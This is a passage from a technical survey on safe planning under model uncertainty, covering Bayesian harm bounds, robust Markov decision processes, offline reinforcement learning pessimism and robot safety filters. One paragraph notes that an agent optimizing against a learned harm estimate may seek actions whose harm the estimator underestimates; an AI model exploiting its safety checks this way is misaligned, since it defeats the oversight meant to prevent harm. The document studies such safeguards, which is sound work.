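A planner can also build the set without choosing a radius. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for all observations and for harm. Bayes' rule updates each theory's prior probability to a posterior probability as data arrive. The planner keeps the theories that remain plausible and judges each action by the theory that gives it the highest probability of harm.

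To decide which theories are plausible, the planner ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for all actions:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

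The proof has four steps:

1. If one theory is true, the inverse of its posterior does not rise on average as data arrive.
2. The probability that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying their money by ten.
3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
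4. All posteriors together add up to 1, so a theory whose posterior is above α is always among the plausible ones.

The data need not be independent, so the result still holds when the agent's own choices determine what it observes.

The planner keeps the same theories for every action, but their predictions differ more for some actions than for others. Suppose two theories fit the data, with posteriors of 90% and 10%. For a familiar action, both give a 1% probability of harm, so the bound is 1%. For an unfamiliar action, the more probable theory still gives 1%, but the other gives 40%. The bound is the higher of the two, 40%, so a planner with a limit of 5% rejects the action. A planner that averaged the two predictions, weighted by the posteriors, would get 4.9% and accept it.

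The prior replaces the smoothness constant. Suppose one theory predicts that the machine cools steadily and another predicts that it starts to heat up just beyond the recorded settings. Both make the same predictions at every recorded setting, so running the machine there never changes the ratio of their posteriors, and the bound stays high outside the data. If the prior includes only theories of steady cooling, the bound stays low because none of them predicts the danger. The guarantee requires the prior to include the true theory, and choosing α requires a lower limit on that theory's prior probability.

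Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler bound that does not need a list of plausible theories. The bound is the highest product of posterior and harm probability over all theories, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the unfamiliar action above, the highest product is 10% × 40% = 4%. With δ = 5% and a prior of 50% for the true theory, the bound is 0.04 / 0.025 = 160%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the theory with the highest product is cautious enough once there is enough data, but the result gives no figure for how much.

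#### The exploding bandit

They tested these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. If any single reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The threshold is about the average reward of the best action, so the agent can't pursue high rewards without risking an explosion. Each game lasts up to 25 steps. A guardrail blocks actions whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a limit.

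Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. When α was near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. When α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over theories. The 1,024 possible hidden lists have equal priors, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α to be below about 0.00005.

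Estimates with larger values of α were high enough far more often than the theory guarantees. But they were usually too low for actions with a true explosion probability of 50%, so the good overall record came from less dangerous actions. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the limit on explosion risk was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

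### Whether the bounds leave room to act

A strict limit can make such bounds useless even in familiar states. If the permitted probability of overheating is one in a million, the radius at a clearance of 10 degrees must be at most 0.00001 degrees. The machine's radius is 0.1 degrees at the recorded settings, so the planner isn't allowed to run the machine at all. Counting safe runs doesn't help much, because showing with 95% confidence that harm is rarer than one in a million takes about three million runs without harm under the same conditions.

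Much of this looseness arises because an ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the average error, so it includes models that are almost always right but in rare cases far off. Cherenson and colleagues instead limit the largest distance that any part of the probability may move. If engineers can show that the model is never off by more than 1.1 degrees, the worst-case probability of overheating at s = 5 drops from 11% to zero. Such a limit is a much stronger claim about the machine than a limit on average error, and it has to come from physics or design rather than from the record.

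Better theory has made such claims possible in other fields. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Song and colleagues call for research on quantitative risk assessment for AI, which would reduce the need for large safety margins. The bridge example is encouraging for machines with well-understood physics, but less so for learned models of people or markets.

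Dalrymple and colleagues defend guaranteed safe AI against the possible objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the appropriate amount. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit.

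Their first reply keeps the guarantee from being overstated but does not make it useful, because with enough uncertainty no action passes. The second is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to bound everything that could go wrong, including side effects that are irrelevant to the plan, while an AI system has to predict only the plans it chooses. A plan that will probably work may be dangerous enough. The third reply is correct, and it shifts the dispute to whether the stated assumptions are true.

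In the Bayesian version, some simple theories fit any amount of data and still assign harmless actions a high probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues regard this as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. The demonstrations would provide evidence against such theories, though mainly for actions similar to the mentor's.

The computed bound may also be too low in practice. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for a realistic number of theories or search through all the plausible ones, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the bound. An agent that optimizes against such an estimate may learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this.

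## Sequences of actions

A planner that acts repeatedly chooses each action in the state its last action led to. An action it has plenty of data on can therefore lead to a state where it has little data on any available action. An ambiguity set whose radius depends only on how familiar the immediate action is would not restrain the planner from taking that first action, so the robust cost of the first action has to include the ambiguity of all later actions.

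The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the planner observes a state s, picks an action a and incurs a cost c(s, a). The next state s′ then follows a distribution P(s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The planner looks for a *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that minimizes the expected total cost. A cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at each step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to an average length of 10 steps. In most of the literature, the planner instead maximizes rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

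In a *robust Markov decision process*, the planner guards against every distribution in an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, though the field became active only in the mid-2000s.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the robust cost of a state, meaning the lowest worst-case expected total cost that the planner can achieve from s onward. It satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

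V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ × max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P V(s′) ]

This is the min-max problem for a single action, with the robust cost of the next state as part of the outcome. Since V appears on both sides, the planner solves the equation by *robust value iteration*:

1. Start with any guess for V, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state-action pair, find the distribution in 𝒫(s, a) with the highest expected V.
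3. Multiply this expected value by γ and add the immediate cost c(s, a).
4. Set the new V(s) to the lowest result among the actions available in s.
5. Repeat from step 2 until V hardly changes, then choose the action with the lowest result in each state.

Each round multiplies the largest remaining error in V by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 100.

Step 2 is easy for a total variation ball of radius r. The worst distribution moves probability r from the next states with the lowest V to the state with the highest. Suppose three next states have robust costs of 0, 4 and 10 and predicted probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so the expected cost is 1.8. With a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution moves 10 percentage points of probability from the state with cost 0 to the state with cost 10, which raises the expected cost to 2.8.

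Suppose a truck stands at a junction, 5 hours from its depot by highway. It can also turn off, reach a forest road after 1 hour, and drive through the forest in a predicted 2 hours. Many trucks have taken the turn, so its radius is 0. Few have driven through the forest, so the radius there is 0.4, and the worst possible next state is being stuck, which costs another 10 hours. Without discounting, value iteration gives these robust costs in hours:

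| Round | Stuck | Forest road | Junction | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | turn off |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | turn off |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 | highway |

The danger of the forest road doesn't affect the cost calculated for the junction until the third round, because each round carries information back by one step. A controller that plans two steps ahead, as in round 2, would turn onto the forest road. Widening the ambiguity set in unfamiliar states therefore restrains a planner only if the planner looks far enough ahead to reach those states, or adds an estimate of the robust cost after its last planned step.

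### Rectangular sets

Value iteration finds the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. This is correct if the ambiguity set is *rectangular*, meaning that any distribution in one pair's set can occur with any distribution in another's, just as any permitted value of x in a rectangle can go with any permitted value of y.

Rectangularity makes the problem easy because nature then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. In each state, nature picks a distribution instead of an action, and its choice in one state never limits its choice in another.

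A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, keeps the states separate but allows links between the actions available in the same state. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) uses such sets and solves the problem as a series of convex one-step problems. With these links, the best policy may have to choose at random between actions, whereas with a separate set for every state-action pair there is always a best policy that does not randomize.

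#### Why coupled sets can be hard

Sometimes a planner's evidence concerns many pairs at once. For example, it may show that the model's error is small on average over the record, but not where the error lies. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2023) describes earlier methods whose ambiguity sets limit only this average. Finding the best policy for such a set can be NP-hard, so these methods use approximations.

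Grand-Clément's proof of NP-hardness, adapted from Goh and colleagues, uses a problem in which the planner has no choices to make. A traveler moves among n cities along one-way roads, starting from home, and earns a reward of 1 for every step spent at home. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road to make the reward as low as possible. The probabilities of the roads out of each city add up to 1, as usual, but the probabilities of the roads into each city must also add up to 1, so nature can't choose the probabilities for each city separately.

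1. Under this condition, the average time between visits home is at most n steps.
2. For a given average, varying return times yield a higher discounted reward than constant ones. The total reward is therefore at least 1 / (1 − γⁿ), and nature can reach this minimum only if the traveler always returns after exactly n steps.
3. That is possible only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

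Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Without the condition on arrivals, nature could trap the traveler in a loop away from home, if there is one, and value iteration would find this quickly.

The set in this proof is convex, so convexity does not guarantee that a problem with coupled sets is tractable. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites the same conclusion from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Another hardness proof uses many linear constraints. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies the milder case of a single constraint shared by all pairs.

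Some coupled sets are easy to handle. Suppose every pair's distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that all pairs share. If costs do not depend on the next state, robust value iteration still works. But Grand-Clément shows that each policy then has the same worst-case cost as it would if the pairs had separate sets, so knowing about the coupling does not make the planner any less cautious.

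### Radii from counts

Wang and Zou build a rectangular set from offline data. Their record consists of transitions, each with a state, an action, a cost and the next state. The nominal distribution for a pair gives each next state the frequency with which it followed that pair in the record. The set is a total variation ball around it with radius

r(s, a) = the smaller of 1 and √( S ln(SA/δ) / (8 N(s, a)) ),

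where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N(s, a) the number of times the pair appears in the record, and δ the permitted probability that any of the sets misses the truth.

For S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.29 after 100 samples of a state-action pair and 0.029 after 10,000. Reaching 0.05 takes about 3,340 samples per pair, or roughly 134,000 transitions for all 40 pairs. With eight samples or fewer, the radius is 1 and the set contains every distribution over the ten states.

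The constant in the formula is large enough in this example but too small when there are very few states. With two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, at least one set excludes the true distribution about 14% of the time if both next states are equally likely after every action.

For a state-action pair that never appears in the record, the set also contains every distribution. Wang and Zou scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume a reward of 0 for such a pair. In terms of costs, this means the highest immediate cost followed by the worst state. The planner therefore picks an untried action only if every action in that state has the highest possible robust cost.

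Unlike a radius that grows with distance, this radius needs no smoothness constant, but data on one state-action pair don't shrink the ambiguity set for similar pairs. The ambiguity set for an untried speed setting contains every distribution, even if the setting lies between two others with a million samples each. The planner also needs a complete list of states.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets have uniform coverage, so the robust cost of the selected policy is an upper bound on its true cost.

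### A set that can miss the truth

Wang and Zou also propose a set based on the chi-square divergence. It contains the distributions P with

Σ over s′ of (P(s′) − P̂(s′))² / P̂(s′) ≤ 48 ln( 4SAN / ((1 − γ)δ) ) / N(s, a),

where P̂ is the nominal distribution and N the total number of transitions in the record. They intend it to be smaller than the total variation ball, and it does not have to contain the true distribution.

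A planner can do without coverage because its choice depends on the expected future cost of each pair, which is a single number. Estimating this number takes less data than estimating the probabilities of all S next states. Let ε be the permitted loss compared with some chosen policy, and let C measure how poorly the record covers that policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of transitions needed is

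- S² C / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) with the total variation set
- S C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) with the chi-square set.

For ten states and γ = 0.9, these expressions differ by a factor of 100. The chi-square result matches the best order any method can achieve, but only once the record exceeds a minimum size, which grows with the inverse square of the share of the rarest recorded pair.

Wang and Zou describe the chi-square set as a subset of the total variation ball, but with their constants this is true only if there are at least about 100 states. In the example with ten states, γ = 0.9 and 100 samples for each of the 40 pairs, the chi-square limit is about 9.0, which allows probability 1 on any next state that followed the pair at least 11 times. The total variation ball allows at most 29% of the probability to move.

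The same chi-square set gives probability zero to every next state that never followed the state-action pair in the record. A next state with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. If it is absent, the planner treats it as impossible after this action, even if it is a disaster.

Average performance can be good despite such an omission. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, the total cost is at most 100, so an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of immediate and permanent disaster adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost. A policy within 0.1 of the best one can therefore carry that extra risk. A chance constraint requires an upper bound on the probability of disaster, which the chi-square theorem does not provide. The total variation set provides one because it can assign probability to any state on the list.

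### The set as a penalty

In *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed record, most methods do not use ambiguity sets. They make rarely tried pairs look worse by subtracting a penalty from their estimated rewards, a principle known as *pessimism*. Wang and Zou show that the robust update has the same form. Define

b(s, a) = γ × [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P V(s′) − E_P̂ V(s′) ].

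The robust Bellman equation then becomes

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ E_P̂ V(s′) ].

This is the ordinary equation for the nominal model with b(s, a) added to the cost. For the total variation set, the penalty is at most

γ × r(s, a) × (highest V − lowest V).

The gap between the highest and lowest V takes the place of the sensitivity L used for a single action. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, this gap is at most 10. In the example with ten states, the penalty is therefore at most 2.6 for a pair with 100 samples and 0.26 for one with 10,000. If all states have about the same robust cost, the penalty is small even for a pair that nobody has tried, because it hardly matters which state comes next. Planners with neural-network models use penalties of the same form but have to estimate unfamiliarity without counts.

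### Covering only the comparison policy

Early guarantees for offline learning required the record to cover every state-action pair. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) contrast this all-policy coverage with *single-policy coverage*, which requires good coverage only of the pairs that one comparison policy visits.

This extends the guarantee against a single comparison action. If the total variation sets contain the truth, adding up the effect of the radii along the comparison policy's path limits how much more the chosen policy can cost:

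extra cost ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ) × (highest V − lowest V) × average radius on the path.

The average weights each pair by the share of discounted time that the comparison policy spends there. Pairs that the policy never visits do not affect the average, however wide their ambiguity sets are.

Wang and Zou measure coverage with a number, C. For each state-action pair, they take the share of time that the comparison policy spends there, cap it at 1/S, where S is the number of states, and divide it by the pair's share of the record. C is the largest result. If the comparison policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.1% of a record with ten states, C is at least 100, and the planner may need 100 times as much data as with C = 1. If the record lacks a pair that the comparison policy visits, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

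Even with good coverage, a useful guarantee requires a lot of data. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying the average radius can be as high as 180, while no policy can cost more than 10 in total. A radius of 0.05 on the whole path then allows a loss of 9. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a radius of about 0.0056, which takes about 271,000 samples of each pair on the path in the ten-state example.

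Counting pairs still requires far less data than looking for whole sequences. If a record contains runs of 20 steps, with one of two actions chosen at random at each step, only about one run in a million matches any given plan throughout. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with their length, which Jiang and Xie call the *curse of horizon*. It affects methods that evaluate a policy by reweighting complete runs, even when the problem has a single state and a moderate number of samples of each action would be enough.

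The data must meet a stricter requirement if the world may have changed since they were collected. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) uses an ambiguity set of fixed size for possible changes in the world and adds a separate penalty for scarce data. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends this combination to large state spaces. Both methods require data on the states that the comparison policy would reach under the altered dynamics as well as under the original ones. For example, a driver who may face ice needs data on skidding, even if all the recorded trips were on dry roads.

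Wang and Zou tested their approach on a randomly generated problem with 30 states and 20 actions, and on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and must avoid holes. They added 40 transitions at a time and ran each method ten times. The robust planner and a planner with a penalty on rarely tried state-action pairs improved at similar rates. A planner that treated the estimated model as exact improved much more slowly and sometimes settled on a worse policy. In the tests with partial coverage, however, half the data came from the optimal policy's actions, so the data covered that policy well by design. Wang and Zou reported average reward but not how often each planner fell into a hole.

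### How errors add up

A small error at each step can become a large one over many steps. Suppose the true distribution of the next state is always within total variation distance r of the prediction. One can then imagine the predicted and the real process running side by side, matched so that they move to the same next state as often as possible. They separate with probability at most r at each step, so they are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − r)^T. For any event within those T steps, such as harm,

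|true probability − predicted probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − r)^T ≤ T × r.

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, attribute this bound to Bian and Abate and give an example that attains it exactly. For the sets with ten states, it gives the following limits on the error in the probability of harm:

| Steps | 100 samples per pair | 10,000 samples per pair | 1,000,000 samples per pair |
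|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 97% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 25% |

The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a planner needs 100 times as much data to keep the same error limit over ten times as many steps. Limiting the error to 5% over 100 steps requires a radius of about 0.0005, which takes 33 million samples of each pair.

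If the radius varies, T × r is replaced by the sum of the radii along a path, averaged over the model's predicted paths. One step with a radius of 0.5 adds as much to this sum as 50 steps with a radius of 0.01. A planner with a limit on total harm can therefore take a long route through familiar states, but only a very short one through unfamiliar states.

Many tasks have no fixed length. For these, Spork and colleagues give a bound of r times the expected number of steps until the event either happens or becomes impossible. If a delivery takes 12 steps on average and ends either safely or in an accident, a radius of 0.029 allows an error of about 35% in the probability of an accident, even though some deliveries take much longer.

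### When separate worst cases exaggerate the danger

For long horizons, these bounds approach 1 even if the model is good. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that the actual difference is usually much smaller. The bound is exact only if every error leads toward the event and the process never recovers.

A total variation ball allows this worst case almost everywhere, because it lets the process jump from any state straight to harm. Physical knowledge can rule out such jumps. Suppose a machine overheats only after three bad steps in a row, and any normal step in between cools it down completely. If the model predicts no bad steps and the radius is 0.029, the probability of three in a row is at most 0.029³, or about 0.0024%. Such a run could start at 98 points in 100 steps, so the probability of overheating is at most 0.24%, compared with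 95% if the machine could jump straight to overheating.

Rectangular sets also combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a drone flies east and back, each leg takes 10 minutes in still air, and a steady wind of unknown direction adds 2 minutes to one leg and takes 2 minutes off the other. With separate sets for the two legs, the worst case is a headwind both ways, which makes the flight 24 minutes instead of the actual 20. If the battery lasts 22 minutes, the planner cancels a safe trip. Grand-Clément gives an abstract version, in which one unknown probability governs two states and the worst value for one is the best for the other.

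Separate sets also leave out what the planner will learn as it acts. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, one of two switches always works and the other always causes a fault, but the planner doesn't know which is which and has to press a switch 20 times. If it picks one at random, observes the result and then keeps to the switch that works, it expects 0.5 faults. If it picks at random every time, it expects 10. Separate sets for the two switches allow both to be faulty on every press, so the worst case is 20 faults whatever the planner does. A Bayesian planner that considers each possibility in turn would see the value of trying a switch.

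Statistical errors partly cancel as well. Suppose a plan visits 40 different pairs, and the model's error in the cost of each is independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guarding against an error of two standard deviations at every step adds 8 to the cost. The total error has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so guarding against two standard deviations of the total adds about 1.3. The errors don't cancel this way if they have a common cause, such as a trend that the model extrapolates at every step.

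A common cause that is missing from the state can even make the robust cost too low. Suppose there is a 2.9% chance that the machine has a hidden leak, which makes every step bad. The first step is then bad with a probability of 2.9%, which is within the radius. After one bad step, a second is certain, but the robust calculation still gives it a probability of at most 2.9%. The machine therefore overheats with a probability of 2.9%, about twelve times the limit of 0.24%. To avoid this, the planner has to include the leak in the state or compare complete theories that each hold at every step. With a short list of theories, it can check a given policy under each one. Finding the best policy is harder, because even with two theories the best policy may depend on everything the planner has observed so far.

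## Estimating unfamiliarity in learned world models

Planners that use large neural networks to predict what a robot's cameras will show have to estimate unfamiliarity, usually from the networks' own predictions. Counting how often an action has been tried works when there is a short list of states, but camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count is zero. Distance from the data works if an engineer can supply a limit on how fast outcomes change, but nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the network's error grows. Distance between images is also a poor guide, since a slight camera movement changes most pixels, while a crack in a part changes only a few.

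### Ensemble disagreement

The most common estimate uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same record:

1. Train several networks, often five, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each starts from different random weights and may also get its own random resample of the record.
2. For a new state-action pair, compute each network's prediction.
3. Measure how far apart the predictions are, for example by their standard deviation or by the largest distance between any two.

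Training fits all the networks in the ensemble to the recorded outcomes, so their predictions are similar near the data. Where there is no nearby data to constrain them, the predictions depend on each network's random starting weights and can differ.

In the machine example, suppose five networks all predict a cost of 4 at x = 1, the edge of the data. At x = 4 they predict 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.62. The true cost is 10, so the mean is off by 9, more than 14 times the standard deviation. The networks' disagreement correctly indicates that x = 4 is less familiar than x = 1, but it does not measure the size of the error.

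Predictions can also vary because the outcome is random, and more data would not change that. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two causes with the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The divergence is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the predicted distributions pooled, minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. The divergence is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, even a wide one.

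For two networks that predict normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means a distance Δ apart, the version they use equals

ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−Δ²/4)).

This measure rises from 0 toward ln 2 (about 0.69), and with K networks it cannot exceed ln K. A planner can compare such a measure with a threshold, but as a penalty it has the same weakness as any radius that levels off far from the data.

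### Penalties, halting states and adversarial models

Three methods from 2020 to 2022 established the main ways of using such estimates in offline reinforcement learning. *MOPO* (2020) adds a penalty. In terms of costs, each imagined step costs

c(s, a) + λ × u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is the estimated unfamiliarity and λ is a weight. Suppose u(s, a) is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and λ is at least γ times the gap between the highest and lowest V. The penalized cost is then at least the worst case over a ball of radius u(s, a). MOPO's main theorem assumes a valid error bound of this kind. It guarantees that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small.

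In practice nobody has such a bound. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO uses a rule of thumb instead, and that the original work tried only one, the highest noise level predicted by any network in the ensemble. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between the networks as the typical choice for such methods, but the noise level doesn't measure disagreement. With either estimate, MOPO resembles planning with an ambiguity set, but the set has no known coverage. In the machine example with the standard deviation as u, a weight of 2 gives x = 4 a cost of about 2.2, so the planner ranks it above x = 1. The weight has to exceed about 4.8 to reverse this ranking.

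*MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones, and sends the planner from every unknown pair to a halting state with a low reward. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the practical rule that a pair is unknown if the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold. In the machine example, that distance is 1.5 at the setting x = 4, so any threshold below 1.5 rules out that setting, whatever its predicted cost.

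MOReL corresponds exactly to a robust Markov decision process in which the ambiguity set of a known state-action pair contains only the nominal distribution, while that of an unknown pair contains every distribution, including the one that moves to the halting state with probability one. The set for a known pair therefore does not cover even small errors in the nominal distribution. MOReL's guarantee has to allow for these errors separately, and *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) explains that the guarantee is tight only if they are small and the best policy rarely reaches unknown pairs.

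The halting state also has to be worse than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs in uncertain regions and shows that this is equivalent to a MOReL-style halting state with a reward of zero. If rewards are never negative, ending a run early loses the remaining rewards. But if a robot receives a reward of -1 per step until it finishes a 50-step task, a run that ends at step 5 totals -5 instead of -50, and the planner would seek out unfamiliar states.

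*RAMBO-RL* (2022) changes the model instead of the reward. It alternates between improving the policy and retraining the model to make the policy do worse while still fitting the recorded data. In theory, the ambiguity set contains every model whose average distance from the best-fitting one, measured over the recorded data, stays below a limit. This limit couples all the state-action pairs, which can make the exact problem intractable. Training therefore replaces the limit with a penalty for fitting the data badly, and the resulting model may not be the worst one in the set.

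*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a variant of MOReL using a similar set, which contains all models whose error on the record is within α of the lowest achievable error. For the machine, this set includes the true model, in which the cost falls up to x = 1 and then rises, because that model fits the record perfectly. A five-network ensemble would contain such a model only by luck, but a search for the worst model could find it. The search could also find a model in which the cost jumps to its maximum just beyond x = 1, unless something limits how abruptly predictions can change. In RAMBO, the network's design and training limit this implicitly, so the method still relies on a smoothness constant that nobody has stated.

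### What has replaced them

Newer methods still use all three ideas. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) keep MOPO's penalty but replace its policy-training algorithm with proximal policy optimization, and they use the method on real robots. The Bayesian method NEUBAY uses disagreement only to decide where to end imagined runs.

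Many robots now plan with *latent* world models, in which an encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state. Training several complete copies of such a model takes a lot of computation. In Hansen and Wang (2026), *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, training a single model with 350 million parameters took 58 days of graphics-processor time. Hansen and Wang estimate unfamiliarity from that one model, for example by repeating a prediction with different random seeds and measuring the spread. Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to imitate the latent model's predictions and measure how much the small networks' outputs differ.

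### Counting unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, is a *safety filter*, which checks the actions that another policy proposes and replaces dangerous ones. Each latent state z has a safety margin ℓ(z). The margin is negative if a classifier recognizes a failure, such as a fallen block, or if the disagreement about the transition into z exceeds a threshold. The safety value is

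V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and [ max over a of V(z′) ],

where z′ is the predicted next state. V(z) is negative if every available sequence of actions leads to a failure or an unfamiliar state. The filter lets the policy's action through if V at the predicted next state is above a small positive number, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it knows. If even that action leads to high disagreement, an extended version stops the robot. As with MOReL's halting state, unfamiliarity counts as the worst outcome, but here there is no reward that could outweigh it.

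One test used a simulated vehicle that had to stay within a lane. The recorded data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. With a calibrated threshold, the filter misclassified 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this error rate to 56%, so the result depends heavily on calibration.

A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked unusual mistook 44% of unsafe states for safe. It failed because of *hallucination*, a typical error of these models in which a prediction looks realistic but does not match what would happen. When the vehicle entered a region missing from the data, the model predicted that it would reappear somewhere familiar and safe. The predicted state looked normal, although the transition to it was impossible. Unfamiliarity therefore has to be measured for the state and action together.

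In a second vehicle test, with an obstacle to avoid, the advantage of counting unfamiliar states as failures disappeared when the data included enough random runs. The data combined 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger with a varying number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. With 10 random runs, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 93%, against 79% for a filter that recognized only known failures. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%. In this test, Seo and colleagues used the vehicle's true position to switch off the unfamiliarity rule outside the mapped area, which was unfamiliar but safe. A robot in the field would not have that information.

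They also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, and ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also unfamiliar states, by variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Also unfamiliar states, by Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

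The simpler variance measure prevented slightly more failures but often kept the robot from finishing, as one would expect if it also reacts to harmless randomness. In a Jenga test, a real robot arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures.

These results are good evidence that the filter works in practice, but its statistical guarantee covers only familiar transitions. The threshold comes from conformal calibration on familiar runs, which limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions by mistake. Because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, the guarantee doesn't limit how many of them the filter misses.

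### Worst-case disturbances in latent space

In October 2026 the same group published a method with an explicit ambiguity set. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train an adversary that shifts the model's prediction toward failure. It may choose any distribution P of the next latent state that meets two conditions:

- the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a φ-divergence) of P from the nominal distribution is at most ε
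- P gives at most a small probability to next states that look unlike the training data.

The limit ε is the same for all states and actions, but the set still varies in width. If the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an adversary that changes only the mean can shift it by up to σ√(2ε). The set is therefore wide where the model predicts a lot of noise, which may not be where data are scarce. The requirement that next states look familiar also keeps unfamiliar outcomes out of the worst case, whereas UNISafe treats them as failures. The set mainly protects against bad luck of a kind that appears in the data, such as a slippery surface. A planner that may go outside the data needs a separate rule for those cases.

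The method works well within that scope. In a simulated task, a robot had to slide one block onto another while the block's weight and friction varied at random. Without a filter, one policy succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54%. A filter based on the model's average prediction hardly changed these rates, but the worst-case filter raised success to 73% and cut failures to 19%. When Seo and Bajcsy fixed the weight and friction, so that the remaining uncertainty came from the cameras and the model, the failure rate was 39% with the average-prediction filter and 18% with the worst-case filter. On a real arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, filtering reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test with 20 trials per method, using the adversary to choose among proposed actions raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

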